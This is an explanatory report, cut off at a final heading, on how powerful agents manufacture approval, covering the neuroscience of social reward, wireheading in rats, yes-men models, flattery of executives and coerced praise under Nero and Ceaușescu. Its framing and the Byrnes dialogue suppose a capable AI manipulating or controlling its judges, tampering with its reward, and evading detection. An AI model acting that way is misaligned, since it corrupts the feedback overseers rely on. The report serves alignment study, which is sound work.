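# How powerful agents manufacture approval: flattery, coerced praise, propaganda and the case of AI

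## What an approval drive is and where it can be tampered with

An approval drive is an innate or built-in motivation that makes other people's good opinion of oneself rewarding. Nearly all humans have one. It helps explain why people return borrowed tools, dress like their friends and lie awake after a clumsy remark. In this report, a judge is anyone whose approval satisfies the drive. Judges are usually free to form their own opinions, so the surest way to win their approval is to do things they have reason to value. The drive therefore usually makes people easier to live with.

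Powerful people can get approval without earning it. A king can promote the courtiers who praise him and imprison the ones who don't. A ruling party can own the newspapers, and a company director can ask for honest feedback in a tone that makes clear only praise is welcome. Manufactured approval is approval that the recipient gets by controlling the judges or their signals, regardless of whether the recipient's conduct deserves it. Rulers have long had this problem, and it has recently begun to interest AI researchers because some of them want to copy parts of human social motivation into future machines. A capable machine motivated by approval might be in a better position than any king to manufacture it.

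### Praise and money in the brain

Approval may be a reward in a literal sense, because it activates some of the same brain areas as money. In *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008) scanned 19 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, in experiments that rewarded them with money or with learning that they had a good reputation with others. A good reputation strongly activated the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain that is central to learning from reward, and the active areas overlapped with those for money. In *Praise = money?* (2008), the team's employer, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences, likened working for a good reputation to working for a salary.

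That equation is a bit too simple. Nineteen people is a small sample, and each point in a brain scan covers a very large number of neurons, so two rewards can activate the same point through different cells. Later work mostly supports the overlap. Wake and Izuma (2017) argued for a shared code in *A common neural code for social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, and *Blunted ventral striatal reactivity to social reward is associated with more severe motivation and pleasure deficits in psychosis* (2024) also reports a shared network, which includes the lower part of the striatum. But in *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025), the common activity in the striatum appeared while participants were waiting for a reward. When the reward came, the activity was mainly in areas at the back of the brain, and money and social reward produced somewhat different patterns. It seems fair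 to say that people work for praise in roughly the sense that they work for money, but that nobody has shown that the brain treats the two identically.

In *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self relative to gains for others predicts social media use* (2013), the social reward was words that participants believed other people had used to describe them, and that belief was enough to produce a response in the nucleus accumbens. A brain scanner cannot distinguish deserved praise from undeserved praise, and there is no obvious reason to think the striatum can.

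### Byrnes's Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain to inform AI safety, gives the most detailed account of how such a drive might work. He treats the brain as a learning system with a reward function, a built-in rule that scores situations as good or bad. Pain scores badly, and eating when hungry scores well. He argues that some parts of the rule are social. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) separates two of them. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that the friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the special case where the friend is thinking about *me*.

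A brain has no direct access to anyone else's feelings. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a mechanism for how another person's pleasure could still be rewarding. For example, a girl shows a drawing to an older brother she admires. His face and voice set off crude innate detectors in her brainstem, much as a skittering spider would set off others. The detectors raise a sort of flag that means "I am thinking of a person", which turns her attention away from the sensations of her own body for a fraction of a second. Her brain keeps modelling feelings during that gap, and because her own are out of the way, the evolutionarily older parts of her brain treat whatever feeling turns up as his. When he grins, that feeling is pleasure, and because she counts him as a friend, his pleasure produces reward in her.

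At that moment he is looking at her drawing and thinking about her, so she learns to want him to feel pleasure *when he thinks of her*, that is, to like her. In this proposal, one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, because it fires hardest at moments such as eye contact, when the other person usually has us in mind.

Approval is more rewarding when the other person is a friend and when the encounter feels important, which is why Byrnes often speaks of "friends and idols". A thirteen-year-old may agonize over a seventeen-year-old's opinion but shrug off a forty-year-old's. With an enemy, the effect reverses, and annoying the person becomes rewarding.

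The judge doesn't have to be in the room either. People feel jittery when they see a spider, but also when somebody tells them one is behind the sofa, because the brain learns to predict the reaction from the thought, and the prediction alone can set it off. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to approval, so the girl can picture her brother's grin on the way home and get a faint version of the reward. He guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that pride is largely what it feels like.

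His example of where this leads is Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Perhaps Bob's friends adore wine. They light up when he talks about it, he enjoys that, and after a while he enjoys simply imagining how he would look to them with a glass in his hand. But Bob might also have loved wine to begin with. In that case, Byrnes suggests, he comes to admire other people who love it, and then feels proud of being the sort of person *they* would admire. Bob's own tastes have then helped determine whose approval matters to him.

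All of this is a hypothesis. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the neuron groups at the centre of the circuit, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, as hypothesized. In the 2024 essay, he is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictions, but calls the specific social instincts built on top of them speculative and "oversimplified at best". A revised preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still framed as a sketch. The imaging studies don't test the hypothesis, because many other theories could also explain why praise activates the striatum. But the argument about manufactured approval assumes only that approval is rewarding, that the reward depends on the *apparent* feelings of other people, and that some people's feelings count for more than others'.

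### The rat and the lever

In the early 1950s at McGill University, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered, more or less by accident, what happens when an animal can get at its own reward signal. Norgren (2015), a former student in Olds's laboratory, recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds, a psychologist with little practice in brain surgery, aimed an electrode at a rat's midbrain but placed it well forward of there. He then let the rat wander on a table top and switched on the current from time to time. If he did so when the rat was in a particular corner, the rat tended to return there, and its preference moved when he changed the spot.

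Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported an experiment in which rats controlled the electrical stimulation of their own brains. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the procedure. Each rat sat in a box with a large lever, and for three hours every press sent a pulse of current into its brain. For another thirty minutes the lever did nothing. The experimenters compared the share of time the rats spent pressing in each period. Rats with the electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed repeatedly with the current as their only reward. Olds and Milner called the reward's control over the animals "extreme, possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used".

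Later experiments measured how extreme the effect was. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat that got no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in its first hour, by chance, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current, 200 presses an hour was a modest result. Electrodes in the rear of the hypothalamus often produced around 5,000 presses an hour, and one site in the midbrain produced 7,000. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal and tolerated more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would tolerate for a meal.

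A maze experiment by Olds showed that rats remembered the pulses and sought them out, rather than just acting on a twitch or itch that each pulse set off. The rats' only reward was a pulse at the far end of the maze. Their first run on the first day took more than 100 seconds on average. On the fourth day, their first run took 12 seconds, even though they had not yet received any current that day.

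Olds's essay *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* describes rats that had 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough for an adequate meal. When Olds's group added a second pedal that stimulated their brains, the rats gave up food almost entirely and would have starved if the experimenters hadn't stepped in.

This is the standard picture of wireheading, a word from science fiction that means obtaining a reward signal by acting on the signal or its source, without achieving what it was meant to track. In a rat, reward normally tracks food, mates and other things that keep rats and their offspring alive. The pedal delivered the signal without them. (When an AI agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, researchers speak of reward tampering.)

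Not every rat pressed until it dropped, though the popular version of the story leaves this out. Olds found that animals with electrodes in the hypothalamus went on for as long as they physically could, in one case for 26 hours at more than 2,000 presses an hour. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, the region that had made the 1954 paper famous, pressed about 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day, apparently because it had had enough. So whether a reward that one controls stays rewarding seems to depend on where in the system one controls it. That is a reason not to assume that a flattered ruler must be insatiable, or must get bored.

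### From conduct to reward in five places

Approval makes a social kind of wireheading possible, and this kind needs no surgeon. The signal that a person finds rewarding passes through other people on its way, and one can bribe, frighten, mislead or replace other people. The full path looks like this:

conduct → the judges' opinion → what the judges express → what the agent perceives → reward

I cook a good dinner. My guests think it is good and say so. I hear them, feel pleased, and cook that way again. When nobody interferes, each step carries some information about the one before. But the drive responds only to what arrives at the end, and an agent who wants the reward can interfere at any of five points.

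1. Choosing the judges. A student shows every essay to the one friend who loves everything she writes.
2. Changing their opinion. A cook whose sauce has burnt tells the guests, before they taste it, that the dish is supposed to be bitter.
3. Controlling what they express. A lecturer collects signed course evaluations before handing out the grades.
4. Faking what is perceived. An amateur comedian adds recorded laughter to a video of his act, plays it back and feels funny.
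5. Triggering the reward directly. A clerk on a dull afternoon daydreams about the speeches at his own retirement party.

Much of this is innocent. People are entitled to choose their friends, and changing someone's opinion with a good argument is a proper part of conversation. Each case becomes a problem to the extent that the reward no longer depends on the conduct. If the cook had explained bitter greens to a guest who had never eaten them, and the greens were good, the guest's new opinion would be better than the old one. Talking the guest into approving of the burnt sauce would make the guest's opinion worse.

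The five also differ in what they leave intact. The lecturer's students still know that the course was bad and could say so to someone who offered them anonymity. The cook's guests, if they believed him, no longer know that anything went wrong. In the comedian's case, there may be no judge at all. The clerk's daydream is a milder version of the rat's pedal, and the mildness protects most people, because imagined applause isn't satisfying enough to keep them from going back to work.

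### Why power changes what the drive does

Power here means control over what happens to the people who judge you: whether they keep their jobs, homes or freedom, and what they can read and hear. It is always power over particular people. For example, a village schoolteacher has a fair amount of power over the pupils, while a billionaire may have none over a film critic in another country.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat as equals, and Ana wants Ben to think well of her. She could do her half of the washing-up. She could try to convince him that she has done it when she hasn't, but he would see the dirty dishes. She could bully him into saying that she is a wonderful flatmate, but he would move out and tell their friends why. Washing up is the easiest way to get what she wants, so her approval drive makes her a decent person to live with.

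Now suppose Ana owns the flat, employs Ben and sponsors his visa. Her drive is as strong as before, but Ben could lose his home, his income and his right to stay in the country if he complains, so he will probably tell her that the kitchen looks fine. She may still do the washing-up out of habit or kindness, but her wish for his approval no longer gives her much reason to. This can happen without any malice on her part, and even without her noticing, and people in her position do tend to end up surrounded by yes-men.

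Byrnes discusses the general worry in a dialogue between an imaginary pessimist and optimist, with a future superintelligent machine in mind. The pessimist thinks Approval Reward can make people of comparable power cooperate, because they can catch and shame one another, but can do little else. Byrnes uses himself as an example. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and this comes to mind because getting caught is at least conceivable. An agent with enough power and skill could make plans in which getting caught is inconceivable, and then nothing would hold it back.

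The optimist replies that Byrnes has misdescribed his own conscience. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, and he will happily annoy people by disagreeing in public if he is sure that he is right. So he can't only be protecting his standing with them. He takes pride in being honest, and imagined approval keeps that pride going. People also try to live up to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, and nobody schemes to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. (The pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which the hero pays them compliments.)

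The reply has force, but imagined judges have a weakness. Although no ruler can threaten them, they exist only in the ruler's head, and if no real person objects, they may stop objecting too. The pessimist similarly argues that pride needs occasional contact with people who might really disapprove, and that people start to behave badly or irrationally both in isolation and when they hold unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, but one observer's impression of one man is weak evidence.

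Byrnes ends up between the two. He thinks motives like honesty can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but not automatically, and that a lot depends on how a person's pride in them began. Someone who took up honesty because admired people applauded it may have learned mainly to get applause. He has more hope for pride that grows from a feeling the person already had, as Bob loved wine before anyone praised him for it. He traces his own scruples about honesty to a dislike of being confused, which he thinks grew into pride in being clear with others, though he says some details of how that happens are still hazy to him.

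## How advisers to the powerful become flatterers

Rulers seldom have to order anyone to flatter them. People usually work out that agreement pleases whoever they depend on, and many start to agree more without deciding to. This approval is still manufactured, and it is hard to spot because it looks so much like friendship.

### The friend and the imitation

The Greek writer Plutarch described how flatterers resemble friends about nineteen centuries ago in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (Plutarch, translated 1927), an essay whose title means "how to tell a flatterer from a friend". Friends tend to enjoy the same things, so the flatterer takes up whatever his target enjoys. With a scholarly young man, he grows a long beard and talks endlessly about right-angled triangles. With a rich drinker, he shaves off the beard and makes jokes about philosophers. When Dionysius, the ruler of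 Syracuse, was mad about philosophy, so many courtiers drew geometrical diagrams that dust filled the palace. Then Plato fell out of favour, Dionysius went back to wine, and the court lost interest in geometry. Dionysius also had failing eyesight, and at dinner his flatterers bumped into one another and upset the dishes, pretending that they couldn't see well either.

Plutarch thought that the best flatterers imitate a friend's frankness by criticising things that don't matter. If someone shows them a bad piece of writing, they complain about the rough paper and the careless copyist. The flatterers of one King Ptolemy of Egypt would argue with him until midnight over an obscure word or a line of verse, but none of them opposed his cruelty. A king in that position could sincerely believe that his friends regularly contradicted him.

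Plutarch's test for a flatterer is to change your mind and see whether your friend changes his to match. You might praise a man you criticized last week, or announce that you are leaving politics and then that you are staying. A flatterer will agree each time and claim to have thought so all along. Plutarch says he has no use for such a friend, because his shadow does the same job better. The test rightly checks whether an adviser's stated opinion depends on anything besides the ruler's own, but it works only on advisers who don't know about it.

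Flattery also deprives rulers of information about their own abilities, which they might want for reasons other than vanity. Plutarch quotes the philosopher Carneades, who said that the sons of kings learn nothing well except riding. Their teachers praise them and their wrestling opponents let themselves fall, but a horse doesn't know its rider's rank and throws anyone who can't ride. Seeing through the flattery only partly solves the problem. When the runner Crison let Alexander the Great win a race, Alexander noticed and was indignant, but he still didn't know by how much he would have lost.

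### Choosing agreeable company, and making company agreeable

Plutarch describes the flatterer as a schemer who stalks his victim, but Byrnes explains how a ruler can collect flatterers without anyone scheming. Powerful people can choose whom they spend time with, and their own approval drive leads them to choose people whose company feels nice. A governor who feels good after one meeting and hurt after another may start looking forward to meetings like the first and cancelling those like the second, without thinking about flattery at all.

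The underlings have approval drives too, and the governor is important to them, so the person whose job is to correct her may also be the one who most wants to please her. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but says that the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong urge to please and impress them on the spot. They weren't threatening him, and they probably weren't looking to be impressed.

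It matters which of these processes has the larger effect. If the only cause were that rulers pick flatterers, a governor who chose her advisers at random would get honest advice. If the underlings' own drives matter too, some of the honest people she chose would become less frank after a few months in her office. They might still believe they were frank, because they would remember having been so before.

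Some disapproval reaches the ruler anyway, but it may not affect him. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways someone's suffering can fail to trigger sympathy, and he applies the same list to disapproval. Suppose a mayor has closed a swimming pool and the residents are angry with him. He may not think about them, because an aide answers their letters. He may see their anger only as a percentage in a poll, which doesn't set off the innate reactions that a face or a voice would. He may decide that they are his opponent's supporters and enjoy annoying them. He may consider them so unimportant that their opinion hardly matters to him. Or he may mistake polite applause at the town fair for forgiveness.

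Each of these can happen by accident, but the mayor also has a motive to bring them about. Disapproval is unpleasant, so any habit of thought that stops it is rewarding, and he will tend to drift into the easiest one. Byrnes gives the example of a man whose friends disapprove of his interests. He stops mentioning those interests to them, and perhaps loses touch with them and finds new friends who think the interests are cool. An ordinary person who dropped every critic would have few friends left, but the mayor can keep doing it because more people want to know him than he has time for.

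The escape doesn't always work. In discussing sympathy, Byrnes points out that anxiety can hold a person's attention on what he would like to ignore, and something similar presumably happens with criticism. The mayor may forget many compliments but still lie awake over one critical letter. Byrnes doesn't estimate how often people manage to ignore criticism or how often it holds their attention, and his account of why people surround themselves with flunkies rests mostly on introspection and familiar examples.

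### The adviser who reports 65

Flattery can also arise where nobody craves approval. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a firm's effort to make people work can give them a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to know a number, such as the cost of a new harbour. An adviser can investigate and estimate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate tends to be. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. She would like to reward hard work, but nobody will ever learn anything more about the true number, so she can check his estimate only against her own. She therefore pays him more the closer his estimate is to hers.

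This is not a stupid policy. Both estimates scatter around the true cost, and if their errors are independent, the average squared gap between them is the sum of the two error variances:

E[(S − B)²] = σ_S² + σ_B²

The adviser can't change the boss's error, σ_B², but he can reduce his own, σ_S², by working harder, which makes the gap smaller on average. So paying him for a small gap rewards effort, as long as he has no idea what B is.

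Now suppose that he measures the cost of the harbour at 60 million, but gathers from some remarks over lunch that the boss thinks it is 80 million. The remarks were vague, so he gives that belief a weight of one quarter and reports

¾ × 60 + ¼ × 80 = 65.

The weight the adviser gives the hint depends on how accurate it is. Let V be the variance of the boss's estimate around the adviser's own measurement, which is the sum in the formula above, and let T be the error variance of the hint. If the errors follow bell curves and the adviser has no other information, the report that comes closest to B on average gives the hint a weight of V / (V + T). That is one quarter when T is three times V. If the boss had announced 80 in a meeting, T would be zero, the weight would be one, and the adviser would report 80 whatever his own measurement showed.

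The boss thinks the adviser's 65 million is an independent measurement, so she takes it as some support for her view that the harbour will be expensive. If she splits the difference between his number and her own, she budgets 72.5 million, whereas an honest report would have led her to 70 million. Asking more advisers doesn't solve this. If five of them each measure about 60 million and hear the same remarks, all five report about 65 million. Averaging the reports cancels their random errors but not the shift towards her opinion, and five similar reports look like a consensus. She could correct for the shift if she knew exactly what each adviser had heard and how seriously he took it, but she has no good way to find out.

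The advisers also waste effort, because an hour spent finding out what the boss thinks may earn them more than an hour spent on the harbour. If she tries to avoid this by comparing the advisers with one another, they have a reason to find out what their colleagues will report. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, although a flat salary gives them less reason to work hard. He also expects the problem to make firms more centralised, presumably because a subordinate's report is less useful when it partly repeats the boss's own view.

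Hanson objects that real bosses don't behave like the one in the model. The model's boss ought to hide her opinion until the last possible moment, and probably keep her advisers from talking to each other. Bosses who have yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they want to show dominance, or that they have bosses of their own. A manager whose subordinates all disagree with her looks incompetent to her own boss, so she wants agreement while appearing to have asked for independent views. He extends this to chief executives, who have to impress investors and customers.

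The explanation about higher bosses works less well for an absolute ruler, who has fewer people to impress. An approval drive could help explain why such a ruler still reveals her opinions. If agreement simply feels good, she has a reason to let everybody know what to agree with, even if she learns less from them.

*Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012) reports an experiment that supports the idea that bosses pay for agreement that is of no use to them. Each group had one manager and three workers. The workers did a task, and the manager then assigned them unequal payoffs after seeing their performance and their opinions on certain questions of artistic taste and public policy. In one version, the workers could revise their opinions after learning the manager's, and a majority did. In another version, chance decided the payoffs, so agreeing couldn't earn anyone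 money. Some workers still moved towards the manager's view, but comparing the two versions showed that most of the conformity had been strategic. Workers who had done badly at the task conformed more.

Most managers rewarded the best performer, but they also favoured workers who agreed with them about art, though less so when they knew that the workers could have changed their answers. When Robin and colleagues tied the managers' own pay to the workers' output, the managers gave more weight to performance, but some favouritism remained and the workers conformed as much as before. Charging workers a fee for changing an opinion did discourage them from conforming. These were laboratory groups, and taste in art is easy to give way on. Still, the boss in Prendergast's model rewards agreement because it is her only evidence of effort. These managers lacked that excuse, since they could see some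 evidence of performance and a worker's opinion about art was irrelevant to the task.

### When the adviser believes it

Prendergast's adviser reports 65, but he still knows he measured 60. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) analyses a more thorough kind of agreement, in which subordinates come to share their leader's delusions.

In his model, the members of a group each decide whether to carry on with a joint project or stop. A member's payoff is

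θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × average effort of the others],

where effort is 1 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, θ is what the project is worth, and α is the share of a person's fate that lies in his own hands. Everybody sees the same news about θ. People also enjoy looking forward to a good outcome and dread a bad one, which gives them a reason to explain bad news away. The price is that they then carry on when they should stop.

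For example, let θ be +10 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and let α be 0.2. Suppose the news is bad. If an engineer and his colleagues accept it, they all stop work and he expects 0. If his colleagues are in denial, they carry on, and he expects 0.8 × (−10) = −8 even if he stops. But if he fully convinces himself that the news was good, he expects +10 in either case. Denial therefore improves his outlook by 10 when his colleagues are realists and by 18 when they are in denial, while he loses the same amount from his own wasted effort either way. His incentive to join in their denial grows as it worsens his real prospects.

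Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle. It works in reverse when other people's excessive optimism does some good. If the bad news only means the project is worth less than everyone hoped, the engineer benefits from colleagues who keep going, so the truth is less frightening and easier to accept.

A hierarchy makes the influence uneven. An engineer may lose his job if his director ignores the warning signs, but the director loses very little if the engineer ignores them and works too hard on a doomed project. So the engineer's temptation to ignore the signs depends a great deal on whether the director does, while hers hardly depends on him. Bénabou proves that when the imbalance is large enough, there is a range of cases in which the leader's attitude depends only on how much she values hope, and her subordinates follow her into consistent denial or consistent realism.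 He adds that a dictator can therefore carry out crazy policies without constant censorship, because people who have to live under a regime have their own reasons to decide that it is not so bad.

Whether an adviser is shading his report or believes it matters a great deal to anyone who wants the truth. Prendergast's boss could get the adviser to report 60 by paying him a flat salary or letting him answer anonymously. Machiavelli's remedy of permitting a few chosen advisers to speak the truth might also work on him. None of these remedies would help with an adviser who had convinced himself that the answer was 80. He would report 80 even anonymously, and he wouldn't think of himself as a flatterer.

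The evidence for this kind of contagion is mostly circumstantial. Bénabou notes that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares, and that most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point. He also cites research on the housing bubble of the 2000s, which found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak. People who were only pretending to be optimistic would probably not have risked their own money. But these cases don't show that the optimism came from the top, because employees and executives had all been watching the same prices rise.

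### What flattery and power do to decisions

The most detailed study of how flattery affects its recipients concerns American chief executives. In January 2001, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set up for a Fall*, sent surveys to the heads of 1,350 randomly chosen public companies with sales of more than $100 million, and to the fellow executives and outside board directors in a position to flatter them. The final sample had 451 chief executives, and 3,135 potential flatterers replied.

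On average, respondents said that in the past year they had complimented the chief executive 3.64 times in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue, and had agreed with the chief executive's view on strategy 3.31 times without completely sharing it. To measure overconfidence, Park and colleagues asked the chief executives to rate their own strategic judgment and leadership, then subtracted the ratings that the other executives and directors gave them. They also tracked how much each company changed its strategy over the next two years, using figures such as spending on research and advertising, debt, and the range of products it sold.

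Executives with more social standing, measured by things like board seats and elite club memberships, received more flattery (a correlation of 0.31). Those who received more flattery overrated themselves more (0.24), and their companies changed strategy less (−0.29). These relationships are modest. For example, differences in flattery account for about 6 percent of the differences in overconfidence. The most important effect was at companies that were doing badly, where overconfident executives were especially unlikely to change course. Their companies tended to keep doing badly, and boards tended to dismiss them. Among companies with performance at least one standard deviation below average, Park and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more flattery raised the likelihood of dismissal by 64 percent. That is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that most flattered executives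 lost their jobs.

How much flattery an executive received was almost unrelated to how able the potential flatterers privately thought he or she was (−0.03), so it was nearly worthless as a signal of ability. The executives noticed the compliments, since their counts closely matched the flatterers', but they apparently didn't discount them enough.

For most of these executives, the potential flatterers were mainly directors and managers at other companies, who might hope for a recommendation to a board. Only a small portion were subordinates. The flattered executives also heard about operational problems and new competitors about as often as the others did, but changed less in response. Neither result fits the usual picture of a leader whose staff hide the truth. The high-status executives also didn't seek out low-status company or appoint more low-status directors. This is some evidence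 that they had not picked their own flatterers, although low status is only a rough proxy for willingness to flatter.

Flattery was not assigned at random, so the study can't show that it caused the overconfidence. Conceited executives may invite compliments, or people may find it easier to praise someone visibly sure of himself. Park and colleagues' results held up when they controlled for a measure of narcissism and for earlier flattery, and also, among the 313 executives with the necessary data, for how much the executives had overrated themselves the previous year. This makes the reverse explanation less likely, but some unmeasured trait, such as charm, could still attract flattery and also make a person reluctant to change course. The 64 percent figure also depends on the statistical model being right about each of the several steps from compliments to dismissal.

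Experiments on power and advice help with the question of cause, though they involve no flattery. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies. In the first, a field survey, professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how well they took advice. The second gave people an advice-taking task and asked how powerful they were. The last two were experiments that manipulated power. In all four, people with more power used advice less, and greater confidence in their own judgment seemed to explain at least part of the link. In the fourth, the people with more power also gave less accurate final answers.

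The accuracy result counts against one defence of stubborn leaders, that they may have risen because their judgment is good and so are sensible to ignore advice. That could be true of the professionals in the survey, but it is a much weaker defence when the experimenter decides who gets the power. An earlier version of the work, *Powerful and unpersuaded* (See, Rothman and Soll, 2010), used a power prime, a brief exercise meant to make people feel powerful. Even this raised their confidence in their first judgments and reduced their use of advice. A laboratory session can't show whether the effect grows or fades over twenty years in office.

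Together, the two lines of research suggest why the flattered executives could hear as much bad news as everyone else and still do less about it. Flattery may have made them more confident, and confident people give less weight to what others tell them. If so, honest reports are not enough, because a leader may read an accurate one and decide she knows better. No study here follows the same leaders through every step, from the compliment to the ignored report. All of the studies also come from places where a candid person might lose a promotion or a board seat, which is mild compared with the penalties a dictator can impose for failing a loyalty test.

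## Praise given under threat

The Roman emperor Nero, who died in AD 68, wanted people to admire his singing. His biographer Suetonius (translated by J. C. Rolfe and published by Fordham University) writes that Nero had a weak, husky voice but worked hard to train it. Nero summoned the best lyre player of the day, practised lying on his back with a lead plate on his chest, and gave up fruit. When he sang in Naples, some visitors from Alexandria applauded in a rhythm he liked, so he had more than five thousand young men learn their methods. These included a hum called "the bees" and two ways of clapping, "the roof-tiles" with hollowed hands and "the bricks" with flat ones. The leaders earned 400,000 sesterces each.

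Nero's audiences had to applaud him. Tacitus, in *The Annals* (translated 2017), says that at the games in Rome soldiers stood among the seats and hit people who clapped badly or fell silent. Many of the victims came from country towns and had never learned how to applaud. Informers noted who was there and whether they looked cheerful. The future emperor Vespasian nodded off and, Tacitus says, barely escaped with his life. Suetonius reports that during Nero's tour of Greece nobody could leave the theatre while he sang, and that there were stories of listeners who jumped off the wall or pretended to be dead to be carried out.

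These accounts need caution because both men wrote decades after Nero's death, and the Dickinson College Commentaries, a guide to Latin texts, call them scathing about his performances. Prospect magazine reports that historians increasingly dismiss the hostile anecdotes as stock insults that Romans routinely used against their enemies. Tacitus himself complained that fear had falsified the histories written during Nero's lifetime and that hatred had shaped the later ones. The commentaries also cite the historian Ted Champlin, who argues that many Romans were glad to have an emperor who performed. Even Tacitus allows that the city crowd may have been enjoying itself.

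Some of the applause for Nero may have been sincere, but he had no good way to find out. Because he punished people who didn't clap, even his real admirers' applause was worthless as evidence. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, uses him to illustrate that even a dictator can't use his power to learn whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it.

### Why people who object keep clapping

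Preference falsification means publicly stating, under social pressure, a view that one does not privately hold. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) models it as a choice between criticising the government, which may lose people their jobs or friends, and pretending to support it, which brings the discomfort of betraying their own opinions. Kuran assumes that people ignore how their choice might change the country, because one voice among millions makes almost no difference.

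Suppose Irina, a clerk in a ministry, dislikes the ruler, and pretending otherwise causes her 5 units of discomfort. Criticising him alone would be as bad for her as 10 units, but the police can't punish everybody, so that figure drops by 2 for each other person already doing it. With two other critics, the figure is 6, and she keeps quiet. With three, it is 4, and she joins them. Her threshold, the number of open critics she needs to see before she becomes one, is therefore three. If a rise in food prices makes her angrier, so that pretending causes her 7 units of discomfort, her threshold falls to two.

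Suppose ten people in a room each have a threshold, the number of dissenters they need to see before they speak up, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks up whatever the others do. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join in, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are dissenting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak up, but nobody would join in, because everybody else would need to see at least two dissenters.

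Until that first person speaks, all ten people in each version of the room praise the ruler, so a secret policeman who wrote down every word would end up with the same notes in each. Knowing their private opinions might not help him much either, since all ten might dislike the ruler equally and differ only in how much they had to lose.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter devised the original version of this example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), where 100 people in a square have thresholds from 0 to 99 for joining a riot. Again, changing one person's threshold from 1 to 2 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. He suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although only one person's threshold differs.

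Real crowds are probably less sensitive to the exact thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in what individuals do can have this effect. In the room of ten, somebody who normally waits for two dissenters might lose her temper after hearing one, and then all the others would follow.

Kuran uses this kind of cascade to explain why revolutions surprise people who had every reason to foresee them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In May 1978 his wife, Empress Farah, had to ask who Ayatollah Khomeini was. Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

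Flattery therefore can't fully explain the Shah's mistake, because his enemies made it too. Preference falsification hides how widespread discontent is from everyone, including the discontented. It also makes Kuran's theory difficult to test, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. The theory is compatible with a hated government falling next week or lasting another thirty years.

### Ceaușescu on the balcony

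On 21 August 1968, the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu stood in Palace Square in Bucharest and denounced the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. Tens of thousands of people cheered, and many of them probably meant it. Over the next two decades, he received a great deal of praise that is harder to take at face value. Public figures called him "the Giant of the Carpathians", "the Source of Our Light" and "the Celestial Body".

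On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu came out on a balcony above the square to condemn the unrest in Timișoara. Party officials had hastily gathered an audience, and people in it started to jeer and shout. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with this scene. Film of the event shows Ceaușescu's shock. Within four days he and his wife Elena were dead.

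An official rally normally signals to everyone present that everyone else is loyal. Holding one is risky when they aren't, because thousands of people can hear one another. If enough of them jeer, the rest learn within seconds how common dissent is, which they hadn't learned from years of private grumbling.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran extended his theory to the revolutions of 1989. He argues that East Europeans had hidden how they felt and so misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Some of the governments carried out opinion research but were nervous about it. Every issue of Czechoslovakia's official bulletin of poll results carried a reminder to researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances". A secret poll could in principle inform the ruler without encouraging his opponents, but people who fear the government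 have little reason to be frank with its pollsters.

It's less clear how badly Ceaușescu had misjudged his popularity. Gehlbach and colleagues describe him as apparently oblivious. But he knew about Timișoara, since he was addressing the crowd about it, and he may have suspected that many people disliked him while trusting them to behave as they always had. The surprise on his face when they jeered doesn't show that he had thought their cheers were sincere.

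### What a ruler can do with insincere praise

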